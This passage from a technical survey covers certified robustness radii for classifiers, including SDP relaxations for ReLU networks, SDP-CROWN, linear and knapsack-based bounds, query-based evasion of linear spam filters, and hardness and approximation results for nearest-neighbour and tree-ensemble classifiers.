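The formal Lipschitz constant can exceed the true one by more than any fixed factor. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is 0 everywhere, so its true constant is 0. In a formal activation pattern, the first neuron can be on while the second is off, even though their inputs are identical, so the formal constant is 1.

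This problem disappears if no output weight is negative. For any choice of the signs t, the best pattern then switches on exactly the neurons that are active at the input t when there are no biases. Some input therefore produces the best pattern, so the formal and true constants are equal.

Grothendieck's inequality also limits the error of output bounds for these convex networks. Over an ℓ∞ ball around 0, the ReLU relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues becomes the SDP from the three steps, multiplied by the radius of the ball, so its bound is less than 1.783 times the true maximum output. Unlike in general networks, the robustness radius at 0 is exactly the margin divided by L. If the decision flips when the output exceeds a positive threshold, the SDP therefore certifies at least 56% of the true ℓ∞ robustness radius at 0.

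The constant K is also optimal. Raghavendra and Steurer showed in 2009 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, approximating the sign problem within any factor below K is NP-hard. Pairs of neurons of the form ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−w·x) can encode any matrix in a network without negative output weights. So with the conjecture proved, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor for all these networks unless P = NP.

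### Find a change or certify that none exists

Instead of allowing an error in the output, an algorithm can allow one in the distance. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, ask for an algorithm that, given a distance δ, does one of two things:

- It finds a change of ℓ∞ size at most γδ that flips the decision.
- It certifies that no change of size up to δ flips the decision.

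Bisection on δ then gives a certified radius with approximation ratio at most γ, up to a small bisection error. This avoids the difficulty with the last bias, because the algorithm must find an output at least as high as the true maximum within δ, and adding a constant does not affect that comparison.

They prove that such an algorithm exists for classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial g in n inputs, with γ at most a constant times √(log n). It represents the input changes by vectors of length at most δ and solves an SDP for the largest value of g. If this value is negative, no change of size δ can make g positive, and the algorithm has its certificate. Otherwise, it looks for a change that flips the decision:

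1. It splits each vector into a part along e and a part perpendicular to e.
2. It draws one random vector with normally distributed entries. Each input's change is the component of its vector along e, plus the dot product of the perpendicular part with the random vector.
3. It repeats the draw and keeps the best result.

The random changes have the same average products as the vectors in the SDP. Since g contains only products of at most two inputs, its average value equals the SDP's maximum, and each draw reaches at least that average with constant probability. Some changes exceed δ, but each is at most δ plus a normal random number with standard deviation at most δ, and the largest of n such numbers grows only as √(log n). For 784 pixels, the largest is typically a little over three standard deviations.

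For example, let g(x) = −(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_5 + x_5x_1) − 3, which encodes the five-node cycle. At most four of the five products can be negative when every input is δ or −δ, so the largest value of g within distance δ of 0 is 3δ² − 3, and the true radius at 0 is 1. The SDP gives an upper bound of 4.05δ² − 3, which certifies a radius of 0.86. It overestimates the maximum of the quadratic part by a factor of 1.35, but underestimates the radius only by the square root of that factor, 1.16.

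The same square root appears in the limits on γ because, as Awasthi and colleagues point out, achieving a ratio γ for the radius is equivalent, up to constants, to achieving γ² for quadratic programming, the problem of choosing signs to maximise a weighted sum of their pairwise products. The best known polynomial-time algorithm for quadratic programming guarantees a factor proportional to log n. The known hardness result rules out only a factor of (log n)^c for some constant c > 0, assuming that NP has no quasipolynomial algorithms, which take time 2^((log n)^k) for some constant k. The lower and upper limits on γ therefore differ only in the power of log n. The new 3-SAT algorithms are much slower than quasipolynomial, so they do not contradict the assumption about NP.

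Both results extend to learning. If some quadratic classifier makes no errors under changes of size δ, a fast algorithm can learn one with few errors under changes of size δ/γ. No fast algorithm can do much better than the limits for quadratic programming allow unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time. Even finding a classifier with a robust error of 24% under changes of the full size δ is hard in general.

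Awasthi and colleagues apply the same method to networks with one hidden layer but do not derive a ratio from the network's structure. When ReLU(y) is written as (|y| + y)/2, neurons that push the output towards a flip contribute positive multiples of |y|, and neurons that push against it contribute negative multiples. The positive terms resemble the quadratic problem because |y| is the maximum of sy over the signs s = ±1. The random step can make the negative terms much more negative. A negative SDP value still certifies robustness, but when the value is positive, they can guarantee a nearby flip only under conditions on the SDP's solution. They call this unsatisfactory because the conditions are not on the network itself. Some restriction is unavoidable, since the distant-fallback argument rules out even exponential ratios for general networks with one hidden layer.

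They tested the resulting attack on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits, and compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the error. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the SDP attack succeeded on 297 of 300 images where PGD had succeeded and on 244 of 800 where PGD had failed. Robustness to PGD alone would therefore have been a poor estimate of the true radius for many images. Each SDP took 200 seconds to solve.

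### When the relaxation is exact

An SDP bound is exact if the optimal vectors are all parallel to e. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, determines when this happens for a variant of the radius problem, finding the smallest ℓ2 change to the input that brings the hidden layer's outputs within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The usual radius problem is the limit of this variant as ρ grows and the target moves away accordingly.

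For a single neuron with input −1 and target 1, the relaxation is exact except when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. If ρ = 0.8, the output must reach 0.2, so the input has to move by 1.2. The SDP gives only 1.04, because a tilted vector can reach the target region with a shorter move.

For a whole layer, Zhang proves exactness if the target's outputs are all positive, ρ is small compared with the smallest of them, and the starting point is not too far from the target. The weight matrix must also have linearly independent rows, so there can't be more neurons than inputs. These conditions are restrictive because they force every neuron to be active at any input that reaches the target region. The network is linear there, so ordinary convex optimisation would find the smallest change without an SDP. The other condition for exactness applies when the starting point already meets the target, so the smallest change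 is 0.

Adding a second layer usually makes the SDP inexact, even if that layer doesn't change the network's output. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), but the second ReLU adds another vector that can tilt away from e. For the same input and target with ρ = 0.4, the one-layer SDP gives the true distance, 1.6, while the two-layer SDP gives 1.43. In the one-layer SDP, the neuron's vector must end in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in that ball is parallel to e. In the two-layer SDP, the second neuron's vector must end in the ball, so the first neuron's vector only has to end in a region bounded by a hyperbola. Tilted vectors in that region can be nearly as short as the parallel one, and a smaller input change is enough to reach them.

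In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional network, the relaxation of this variant was always exact for one layer at suitable values of ρ. For two or more layers, it was exact only in trivial cases where no change was needed. For the usual radius problem, the relaxation was generally not exact even with one layer.

In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study output bounds from a related SDP called DeepSDP. They prove that the bound for a single neuron is exact if its total input is not negative at the centre of the input interval. For example, if the total input ranges from −1 to 5, the SDP finds the true maximum of 5. If it ranges from −5 to 1, the centre is −2, and the SDP gives an upper bound of 1.125 when the true maximum is 1. The result extends to a layer whose inputs range over a box if each neuron depends on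 only one input, so that the neurons don't interact.

The relaxation is not exact for every network with one hidden layer over an ℓ2 ball, although Azuma and colleagues also state that it is. In one counterexample with two inputs, three pairs of neurons each compute |w·x| for a unit vector w, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees respectively. These values sum to at most 2 over the unit ball. The SDP allows perpendicular vectors of length 1/√2 for the two inputs, which give each pair the value 1/√2 and a total of 2.12. Their proof of exactness treats certain multipliers as constants, although these change with the vectors.

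### SDP-CROWN

The running time of an SDP grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so SDPs are impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an SDP only to improve the linear bounds that CROWN and similar methods pass backwards through the network.

Their method addresses a weakness of these bounds for ℓ2 changes. A linear method needs separate limits for each coordinate to draw lines above and below each neuron, so it replaces the ℓ2 ball of radius ρ with the smallest box that contains it. In n dimensions, the corners of this box are √n × ρ from the centre, so the lines must allow for changes up to √n times as large as the largest in the ball.

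SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bound but recalculates its constant term for the ball itself. The formula for this term comes from an SDP and has one adjustable number λ per layer. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve λ by gradient steps without solving an SDP for each network.

For example, the sum of ReLU(x_i) over n inputs in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around 0 has a maximum of √n, reached when every input equals 1/√n. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU(x_i) above by (x_i + 1)/2, so the linear bound on the sum has the constant term n/2. SDP-CROWN reduces this constant to √n/2. For n = 100, the constant falls from 50 to 5. The x_i/2 terms add at most 5 over the ball, so the final bound falls from 55 to 10, which is the true maximum.

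Chiu and colleagues prove that their bound can be up to √n times tighter than the bounds that treat each neuron separately. This factor compares two relaxations, so it is not an approximation guarantee, which would limit how far the new bound can be from the true optimum.

They tested the method on an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, too large for a traditional SDP. The table shows verified accuracy under ℓ2 changes, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies:

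| Method | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN (linear bounds with optimised slopes) | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN (adds splitting into cases) | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (adds further inequalities) | 6.0% |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while the three linear methods took up to 289. The product of Lipschitz constants took almost no time and certified far more images than any of the linear methods. It can only do so well if the layers stretch their inputs very little, unlike the layers of the deeper networks that Scaman and Virmaux measured. On this network, the share of images SDP-CROWN certified was 16 percentage points higher than the product's share and 61 points higher than α-CROWN's.

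## Linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Some simpler classifiers allow guarantees that ReLU networks don't. A formula gives the robustness radius of a linear classifier. But if the inputs are yes/no features with unequal costs, computing the radius is NP-hard, although a fast algorithm can approximate it as closely as desired. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the difficulty depends on the distance measure.

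### The radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes F(x) = w·x + b, like a network with no hidden layer. A change δ moves the output by w·δ. The most that a change of size r can move it depends on the norm:

- In ℓ∞, every input can move by r in the most damaging direction, which moves the output by r times the sum of the absolute weights.
- In ℓ1, it is best to spend the whole change on the input with the largest absolute weight.
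- In ℓ2, the best change runs parallel to w and moves the output by r times the length of w.

The number that multiplies r is the dual norm of w. The decision flips when the output has moved by |F(x)|, so

r0 = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the output is 20:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Radius | Nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
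| ℓ∞ | 7 | 20/7, about 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |

The dual norm is also the Lipschitz constant, so the Lipschitz certificate is exact for every linear classifier.

A limited input range adds little difficulty. If the inputs in the example can't go below 0, the smallest ℓ1 change lowers the second input from 4 to 0, which reduces the output by 16, and lowers the first input by 4/3, which removes the remaining 4. The total change is 5.33. Changing the inputs in order of weight, largest first, is optimal because the last one can move by exactly the amount needed.

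### Yes/no features and the knapsack problem

A yes/no feature has only two values, so it can't be changed by a small amount. Suppose a spam filter scores an email by the words it contains and blocks it if the score is positive. An email has a score of 10, and adding or removing single words can lower it by 6, 5, 4 or 3. If every change counts equally, making the largest reductions first unblocks the email with the fewest changes. Two are needed here, since the largest reduction is only 6 and the two largest total 11.

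With unequal costs, the task is to minimise the total cost of a set of changes whose reductions add up to at least the score. This is the minimum knapsack problem. Repeatedly picking the change with the largest reduction per unit of cost can give a total far above the minimum. Suppose the score is 10, and change A removes 9 at cost 1, B removes 1 at cost 1, and C removes 1,000 at cost 500. This method picks A and then C, at a total cost of 501, but A and B together cost only 2.

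The problem is NP-hard because it includes the partition problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to half the total. Let each number be both the size of one change and the amount by which that change reduces the score, and let the initial score be S, half the total. The radius is S if such a selection exists and at least S + 1 otherwise. When S is one million, the two cases can differ by as little as one part in a million, so this proof rules out only very accurate approximations.

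Rounding the costs gives an approximation within a factor of 1 + ε for any ε > 0:

1. Guess which change is the most expensive one in the cheapest solution, by trying all n of them. Call its cost M and discard every change that costs more.
2. Round each remaining cost up to a multiple of εM/n.
3. Adding one change at a time, fill in a table with the largest reduction that each total of rounded costs can buy. Take the lowest total that removes the whole score.

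Rounding adds at most εM/n per change, so at most εM overall, and the minimum total is at least M. The algorithm takes about n⁴/ε steps. Dividing its answer by 1 + ε gives a certified radius.

A fast verifier can therefore guarantee a certificate within 1% of the true radius here, whereas for ReLU networks it cannot guarantee even an exponential factor unless P = NP. The table works because each change lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other changes are, so the algorithm needs to store only one number for each budget. The same holds for other scores that are sums of single-input functions, such as ensembles of decision stumps (trees with a single split). In a ReLU network, however, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. The guarantee is already lost when the score includes products of two inputs, since the best known factor for quadratic classifiers grows with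 the number of inputs.

### Evading a filter without seeing its weights

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who doesn't know the weights and can only submit inputs and observe the decisions. The attacker starts with one blocked and one accepted input and wants an accepted input as close as possible to an ideal one.

For real-valued features, a polynomial number of queries is enough to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost. The attacker turns the blocked input into the accepted input one feature at a time until the decision changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, so a binary search on it finds a point close to the boundary. Similar searches from there reveal the relative weights of the other features. The attacker then changes only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost.

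For yes/no features, even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete. When all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm still finds a solution with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from an accepted input and repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. Suppose another solution needed fewer than half as many changes as the algorithm's final one. Setting aside the changes they share, the most helpful change in the smaller solution would lower the score by more than the two least helpful changes in the larger one combined, so the algorithm would have replaced those two with that one.

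They tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the runs, the attack needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and it never needed more than 50% extra. These figures exclude the 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other in which the attacker found no word that changed the decision. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list.

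The guarantee also helps an auditor who knows that a filter is linear but can't see its weights. If the algorithm stops with ten changes, every successful evasion needs at least five.

### One nearest neighbour

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled training points and gives each input the majority label of the k points closest to it. With k = 1, the decision flips when a training point c of another class becomes closer than every point a of the input's own class. In Euclidean distance, an input y is at least as close to c as to a when

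2(c − a)·y ≥ ‖c‖² − ‖a‖²

This condition is linear because ‖y‖² appears on both sides and cancels. For each point c, finding the smallest change that meets the condition for every a is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The radius is the smallest of these minima, so computing it takes one program for each training point of another class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method.

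For example, let the input be (0, 0), with "yes" points A = (0, 2) and B = (0, −2) and "no" points C = (4, 0) and D = (0, 3).

- For C, the conditions are 2y_1 − y_2 ≥ 3 and 2y_1 + y_2 ≥ 3. The nearest solution is (1.5, 0), at distance 1.5.
- For D, they are y_2 ≥ 2.5 and y_2 ≥ 0.5. The nearest solution is (0, 2.5), at distance 2.5.

The radius is 1.5 and comes from C. D is closer to the input, but A lies between them. Without B, only the first condition would apply to C, and the nearest flip would be at (1.2, −0.6), a distance of 1.34. Moving straight towards C would still reach a flip only at distance 1.5. Wang and colleagues show that attacks which move only straight towards training points can overshoot the radius by any factor.

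The programs remain easy to solve if the change is measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ while the classifier still uses Euclidean distance to find neighbours, because they become linear programs.

### Certificates from the dual problem

Each quadratic program has a dual problem, which assigns a nonnegative multiplier to every condition. Any choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the program's minimum, and the best choice gives the minimum itself. Wang and colleagues get a quick certificate by using one multiplier at a time. The bound is then the distance from the input x to the surface halfway between a and c:

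(‖x − c‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖c − a‖)

For each c, the verifier takes the largest such distance over all a, and then it takes the smallest of these values over all c. In the example, the values are 1.34 for C and 2.5 for D, so the certified radius is 1.34, while the true radius is 1.5.

This shortcut has no constant approximation ratio. With "yes" points (99, 10) and (99, −10) and a "no" point (100, 0), the true radius at (0, 0) is 49.5, but the shortcut certifies only 4.9. Moving the three points closer together in the right proportions makes the ratio as large as desired.

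On real images the shortcut was much closer. Wang and colleagues report these average ℓ2 distances over 100 images:

| Images | Neighbours | Certified radius | Exact radius | Smallest change found by their attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 1.370 | 1.491 | 1.491 |
| Clothing | 1 | 1.073 | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Digits 0 and 8 only | 1 | 2.268 | not reported | 2.494 |
| Digits 0 and 8 only | 3 | 2.230 | not reported | 3.089 |
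| Digits 0 and 8 only | 9 | 2.183 | not reported | 3.786 |

The exact computation took under two seconds per image. For each digit, about 54,000 training points belonged to other classes, but the quick bounds ruled out most of them as too far away to matter, leaving an average of 2.5 quadratic programs to solve.

Exact radii also give an exact robust error, which was 27% for the one-neighbour classifier on digits with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. An attack fooled a small convolutional network on 82% of the images, and a verifier could not certify any of the images. On unchanged images, the network had a lower error than the one-neighbour classifier, 1.1% compared with 3.4%. Wang and colleagues do not recommend nearest-neighbour classifiers in general, because these classifiers perform poorly on more complex images.

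### Several neighbours

The decision of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier depends on which k of the n training points are closest to the input. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes how this divides the input space into cells, one for each set of k training points. A set's cell is the region where those points are the k nearest, and k(n − k) linear conditions define it. For 1,000 training points and k = 5, there are about 8 trillion sets, although many of their cells are empty. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) calls searching all the cells intractable for k > 1, and notes that the existing attack based on quadratic programs tries only a few nearby cells.

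The quick certificate still works with more neighbours. With three neighbours and two classes, a flip requires two points of the other class to be closer than all but one point of the input's own class. The verifier therefore takes the second-largest distance over a instead of the largest, and the second-smallest result over c instead of the smallest. The computation takes no longer as k grows, but the gap between the certified radius and the change found by the attack widens. For nine neighbours, the attack's average change was 1.7 times the average certified radius, and the true radius could lie anywhere between them.

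*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) searches the cells outwards from the input until it reaches one with a different label. If the exact version runs out of time, the distance it has searched is a certified radius. A faster approximate version does not provide this guarantee. On various datasets, the method found smaller changes than earlier attacks, so those attacks had overestimated the radius. With one neighbour, the method of Wang and colleagues was faster on all seven datasets in the comparison.

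*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) determines when the robustness radius can be computed exactly in polynomial time. The paper studies the radius as the distance to the nearest counterfactual explanation. In Euclidean distance, computing it takes time n^O(k), which is polynomial for every fixed k. If k is part of the input, the decision version is NP-complete, and the exponent must grow with k unless FPT = W[1].

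Their hardness proof represents the vertices of a graph as training points, with linked vertices slightly closer together than unlinked ones. The radius is smallest if the graph contains a clique of a given size. For a clique of 10 in a graph with 100 vertices and 50 links per vertex, the proof guarantees that the radius differs by only 0.006% between graphs with and without such a clique. It therefore does not show that approximating the radius within 1% is hard. No published result seems to settle how well a fast algorithm can approximate the Euclidean radius when k is large.

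### From knapsack to set cover

Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for every odd k when ℓ1 distance is used both to find neighbours and to measure the change to the input. For k = 1, this holds even with one training point per class. In each coordinate, they place the two training points close together and far from the input. Moving that coordinate has no effect on which point is nearer until it reaches the gap between them, so the attacker must move it nearly the full distance before gaining anything, which makes this a knapsack problem again. Rounding the distance that each coordinate moves approximates the radius as closely as desired, because only one comparison has to change.

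With more training points, one change must reverse many comparisons at once, and the problem becomes as hard to approximate as set cover. The simplest case has yes/no features and Hamming distance, which counts the features that differ. Take a set-cover instance with n elements and d sets, and build a one-neighbour classifier:

- The input has a 0 in every coordinate.
- The only training point of the other class, c, has a 1 in each of d coordinates, one per set, and 0 elsewhere.
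- Each element has a training point of the input's class. In the d set coordinates, it has a 0 for sets that contain the element and a 1 for the others. If m sets contain the element, its point also has a 1 in m − 1 extra coordinates of its own.

The input is at distance d from c and d − 1 from every other point. Changing a set's coordinate to 1 brings the input one step closer to c and to the points of elements outside the set, but one step further from the points of elements inside it. An element's point is therefore further from the input than c as soon as a set containing the element is chosen. The decision flips exactly when the chosen sets cover every element, and changing the extra coordinates never helps, so the radius equals the size of the smallest cover.

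In the earlier instance with sets {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {2, 3} and {4}, the input starts at distance 4 from c and 3 from the other four points. Choosing the first two sets moves the input to distance 2 from c and leaves it at distance 3 from the other points, so the radius is 2.

Dinur and Steurer's theorem therefore implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln n unless P = NP, where n is the number of training points in the input's class. A greedy algorithm guarantees a factor of 1 + ln n for every one-neighbour classifier with yes/no features. For each point c of another class, the algorithm has to reverse a list of comparisons, some of which take several feature changes to reverse. This is a set cover problem in which some elements must be covered more than once, and the greedy guarantee still holds for it.

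The hardness result also holds for real-valued inputs and ℓ1 distance. In the elements' points, the proof replaces the zeros in the set coordinates with 1 − 1/d and the ones in the extra coordinates with 1/d. A set's coordinate then doesn't affect the comparisons until it exceeds 1 − 1/d, so the radius lies between (1 − 1/d)k and k, where k is the size of the smallest cover.

Barceló and colleagues left approximation as an open question, and Artelt and colleagues also report inapproximability results for nearest-neighbour classifiers. With the set-cover construction, the results are:

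| Distance used for neighbours and changes | Classifier | Exact radius | Approximation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | fixed k | polynomial | not needed |
| ℓ2 | k part of the problem | NP-hard | no result known |
| ℓ1 | k = 1, one training point per class | NP-hard | 1 + ε for every ε > 0 |
| ℓ1 | k = 1, many training points | NP-hard | no better than about ln n, no matching guarantee known |
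| Hamming | k = 1 | NP-hard | about ln n, and no better |

For ℓp distances with p > 2, Barceló and colleagues leave open even whether exact computation is possible in polynomial time.

Exact solvers can still handle moderately sized problems. Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for data with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training points in under two minutes, including for the NP-hard problems. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels in one black-and-white image of a handwritten 4 was enough to make a one-neighbour classifier label it a 9.

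## Tree ensembles

A decision tree splits the input space into boxes, and a single pass through the tree finds its robustness radius. But most tree-based classifiers add up the outputs of many trees. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius of such a sum to within even an exponential factor unless P = NP. The radius is easier to compute if every tree has only one split, or if the thresholds in different trees are far apart.

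### A single tree

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because the comparisons along the way only set lower and upper limits on single features. Take this tree:

- If x_1 ≤ 4, the decision is "no" for x_2 ≤ 5 and "yes" otherwise.
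- If x_1 > 4, the decision is "no" for x_2 ≤ 3 and "yes" otherwise.

The input (1, 1) gets a "no". The table shows its distance to each "yes" box, including the ℓ0 distance, which counts the changed features:

| "Yes" box | Smallest change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 ≤ 4, x_2 > 5 | (0, 4) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x_1 > 4, x_2 > 3 | (3, 2) | 2 | 5 | 3.61 | 3 |

The radius is the smallest number in each column, so the nearest box depends on the norm. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes the ℓ∞ radius this way in time proportional to the number of nodes. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to all ℓp norms.

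### Sums of trees

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine many trees. In the simplest form, each leaf holds a number, and the decision is "yes" if the numbers from all the trees add up to more than zero. Each region of the input space now corresponds to a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Thirteen trees with four leaves each have 67 million combinations.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that deciding whether a sum of decision trees is positive for some input is NP-complete. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into m trees. A feature above ½ stands for a true variable. Each tree checks the variables of one clause in turn and outputs −m if the clause is false and 1 otherwise. An assignment that satisfies the formula gives a total of m. If any clause is false, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) =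 −1.

As with ReLU networks, a distant fallback turns this into a result about approximation. The construction lowers every threshold in the clause trees from ½ to a small number δ and adds a tree that outputs m² + 1 when a new feature s exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise. We assume the starting input, all zeros, does not satisfy the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, raising at most n features just past δ flips the decision, where n is the number of variables. Otherwise only s can flip it, and the radius is ½. The ratio between the two cases is at least 1/(2nδ), and writing down δ = 2^−k takes only k bits. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius within even an exponential factor in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. For ReLU networks, the same gap needs either an input with unlimited range or a very steep function. A tree ensemble needs only inputs between 0 and 1, because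 it jumps at its thresholds and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The ℓ0 radius ignores how far a feature moves, so the fallback must change many features. Let the extra tree output m² + 1 only if K new features all exceed ½. The ℓ0 radius is then at most n for satisfiable formulas and exactly K for the others. For every constant c > 0, a large enough K rules out approximation within a factor of D^(1−c), where D is the number of features. A factor of D is trivial to achieve, as with binary inputs.

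### Set cover with trees

The set-cover construction also works for trees, where it needs no fallback or negated variables. Each set has a feature, and each element has a tree. The tree checks the features of the sets that contain its element, one after another. It outputs 1 as soon as it finds a feature above ½, and 0 if it finds none. The ensemble outputs "yes" only if all n trees output 1.

For the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4}, C = {2, 3} and D = {4}, the tree for element 1 checks only feature A, and the tree for element 2 checks A and then C. At the all-zero input, every tree outputs 0. Raising A and B just past ½ makes all four trees output 1, and raising any single feature is not enough. In general, if the smallest cover has k sets, the ℓ0 radius is k and the ℓ1 radius is k/2. Dinur and Steurer's theorem then rules out approximating the radius within a guaranteed factor of (1 − ε) ln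 n in either norm, where n is the number of trees. Adding n − 1 trees that always output 0 gives the same result for forests that decide by majority vote, because an output of 1 then needs the votes of all n original trees.

The approximation factor depends on how many splits each tree makes. With at most two splits per tree, these ensembles can encode the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points of a graph that touch every link. Repeatedly choosing an untouched link and taking both of its ends gives at most twice the minimum number of points. Khot and Regev showed in 2008 that achieving any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of that conjecture in October 2026.

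These results about the radius do not seem to have been published. The closest published theorem, by Artelt and colleagues, rules out exponential approximation factors for sums of trees and for networks, but it concerns a combined score of error and cost, not the radius.

### Overlapping boxes

Kantchelian and colleagues compute exact radii with a mixed-integer program. It has a binary variable for each distinct split and a variable for each leaf, with constraints that make exactly one leaf per tree active and keep the splits consistent (if x < 2 holds, so does x < 5). On handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests had competitive accuracy but consistently smaller radii than the other models tested, which included a neural network and linear classifiers.

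Chen and colleagues instead use the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a point. This holds for intervals on a line because the largest lower limit lies below the smallest upper limit, and it extends to boxes by applying the same argument to each feature. It fails for discs, since three discs can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

To check all ℓ∞ changes of size up to ε, the verifier keeps only the leaves whose boxes the input can reach, and links two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A combination of leaves is possible exactly when its leaves form a clique, so the verifier searches for the clique with the most damaging total. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, this takes time proportional to the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With 20 trees, 8 leaves per tree and two features, n^K is about 10^18 and (2Kn)^d is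 102,400. With hundreds of features and trees, both are too large to be practical.

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute bounds in layers:

1. Take the most damaging reachable leaf of each tree and add up their values. The sum is a valid bound, but it may combine leaves that no single input reaches.
2. Divide the trees into small groups, list the cliques within each group, and add up the worst clique from each group.
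3. Treat each clique as a leaf of a larger tree, whose box is the overlap of its members' boxes, and group these larger trees in turn.

If one tree outputs 1 when x > 5 and −1 otherwise, and another does the opposite, their sum is always 0. For any range of x that includes both sides of 5, the verifier's first step adds the trees' separate maxima and gives an upper bound of 2. Grouping the two trees gives the exact value. The verifier can stop after any layer and still have a valid bound, and the last layer gives the exact value. Keeping the groups below a fixed size makes the running time polynomial, so no fixed size can guarantee even an exponential approximation factor on all ensembles unless P = NP.

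The bounds were much better than this on trained models. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii over 500 inputs for boosted trees, with features scaled to [0, 1]. The linear program is the mixed-integer program without its on-off restriction, so it can spread a tree's output over several leaves.

| Data and training | Linear program | Layered bound | Exact | Smallest change found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
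| Diabetes records, ordinary | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| Digits 2 and 6, ordinary | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| Digits 2 and 6, robust | 0.039 | 0.308 | 0.313 | 0.397 |
| Web spam, ordinary | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |
| Web spam, robust | 0.0024 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.048 |

Across all nine data sets, the average exact radius was between 1 and about 1.5 times the average layered bound, and between 3 and 27 times the linear program's average bound. For the slowest models, Chen and colleagues ran the exact solver on only 50 inputs, so those ratios compare averages over different samples. On one particle-physics data set, the exact solver took over an hour per input and the layered bound took 1.3 seconds. The attack estimated the true radius poorly, and on the ordinary web-spam model the changes it found were on average 35 times too large.

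In other norms, the set of allowed changes is not a box, so it can touch each of several boxes but miss the region they all share. Wang and colleagues therefore also compute the distance from the input to that region. They compared the resulting ℓ1 bounds with the exact solver on five ensembles of 20 trees, measuring the share of test inputs that each method failed to certify as robust and correctly classified. The two methods had the same share on each of four ensembles. On the fifth, it was 8.8% with the bounds and 8.6% with the exact solver.

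### Trees with one split

A stump is a tree with a single split, so an ensemble of stumps is a sum of single-feature functions. In ℓ∞, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute the exact worst-case output one feature at a time. In ℓ0, Wang and colleagues compute how much each feature alone can lower the score and pick the features with the largest effects.

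The problem is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and ∞. The proof turns a knapsack item of weight w and value v into a stump that lowers the score by v once its feature has moved by w^(1/p). The rounding method for knapsack therefore approximates the radius as closely as desired in polynomial time.

Wang and colleagues use a simpler method that rounds distances to a fixed grid. To stay sound, it gives the attacker up to one extra grid step per feature. In ℓ1, the certified radius can therefore fall short of the true one by about one grid step for each feature that the stumps use. This limits the absolute error but not the approximation ratio, because the method may certify nothing when the true radius is smaller than the extra steps combined. In tests on five ensembles of 20 stumps, the share of inputs it failed to certify was at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the exact solver's,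 and it ran 40 to 120 times faster.

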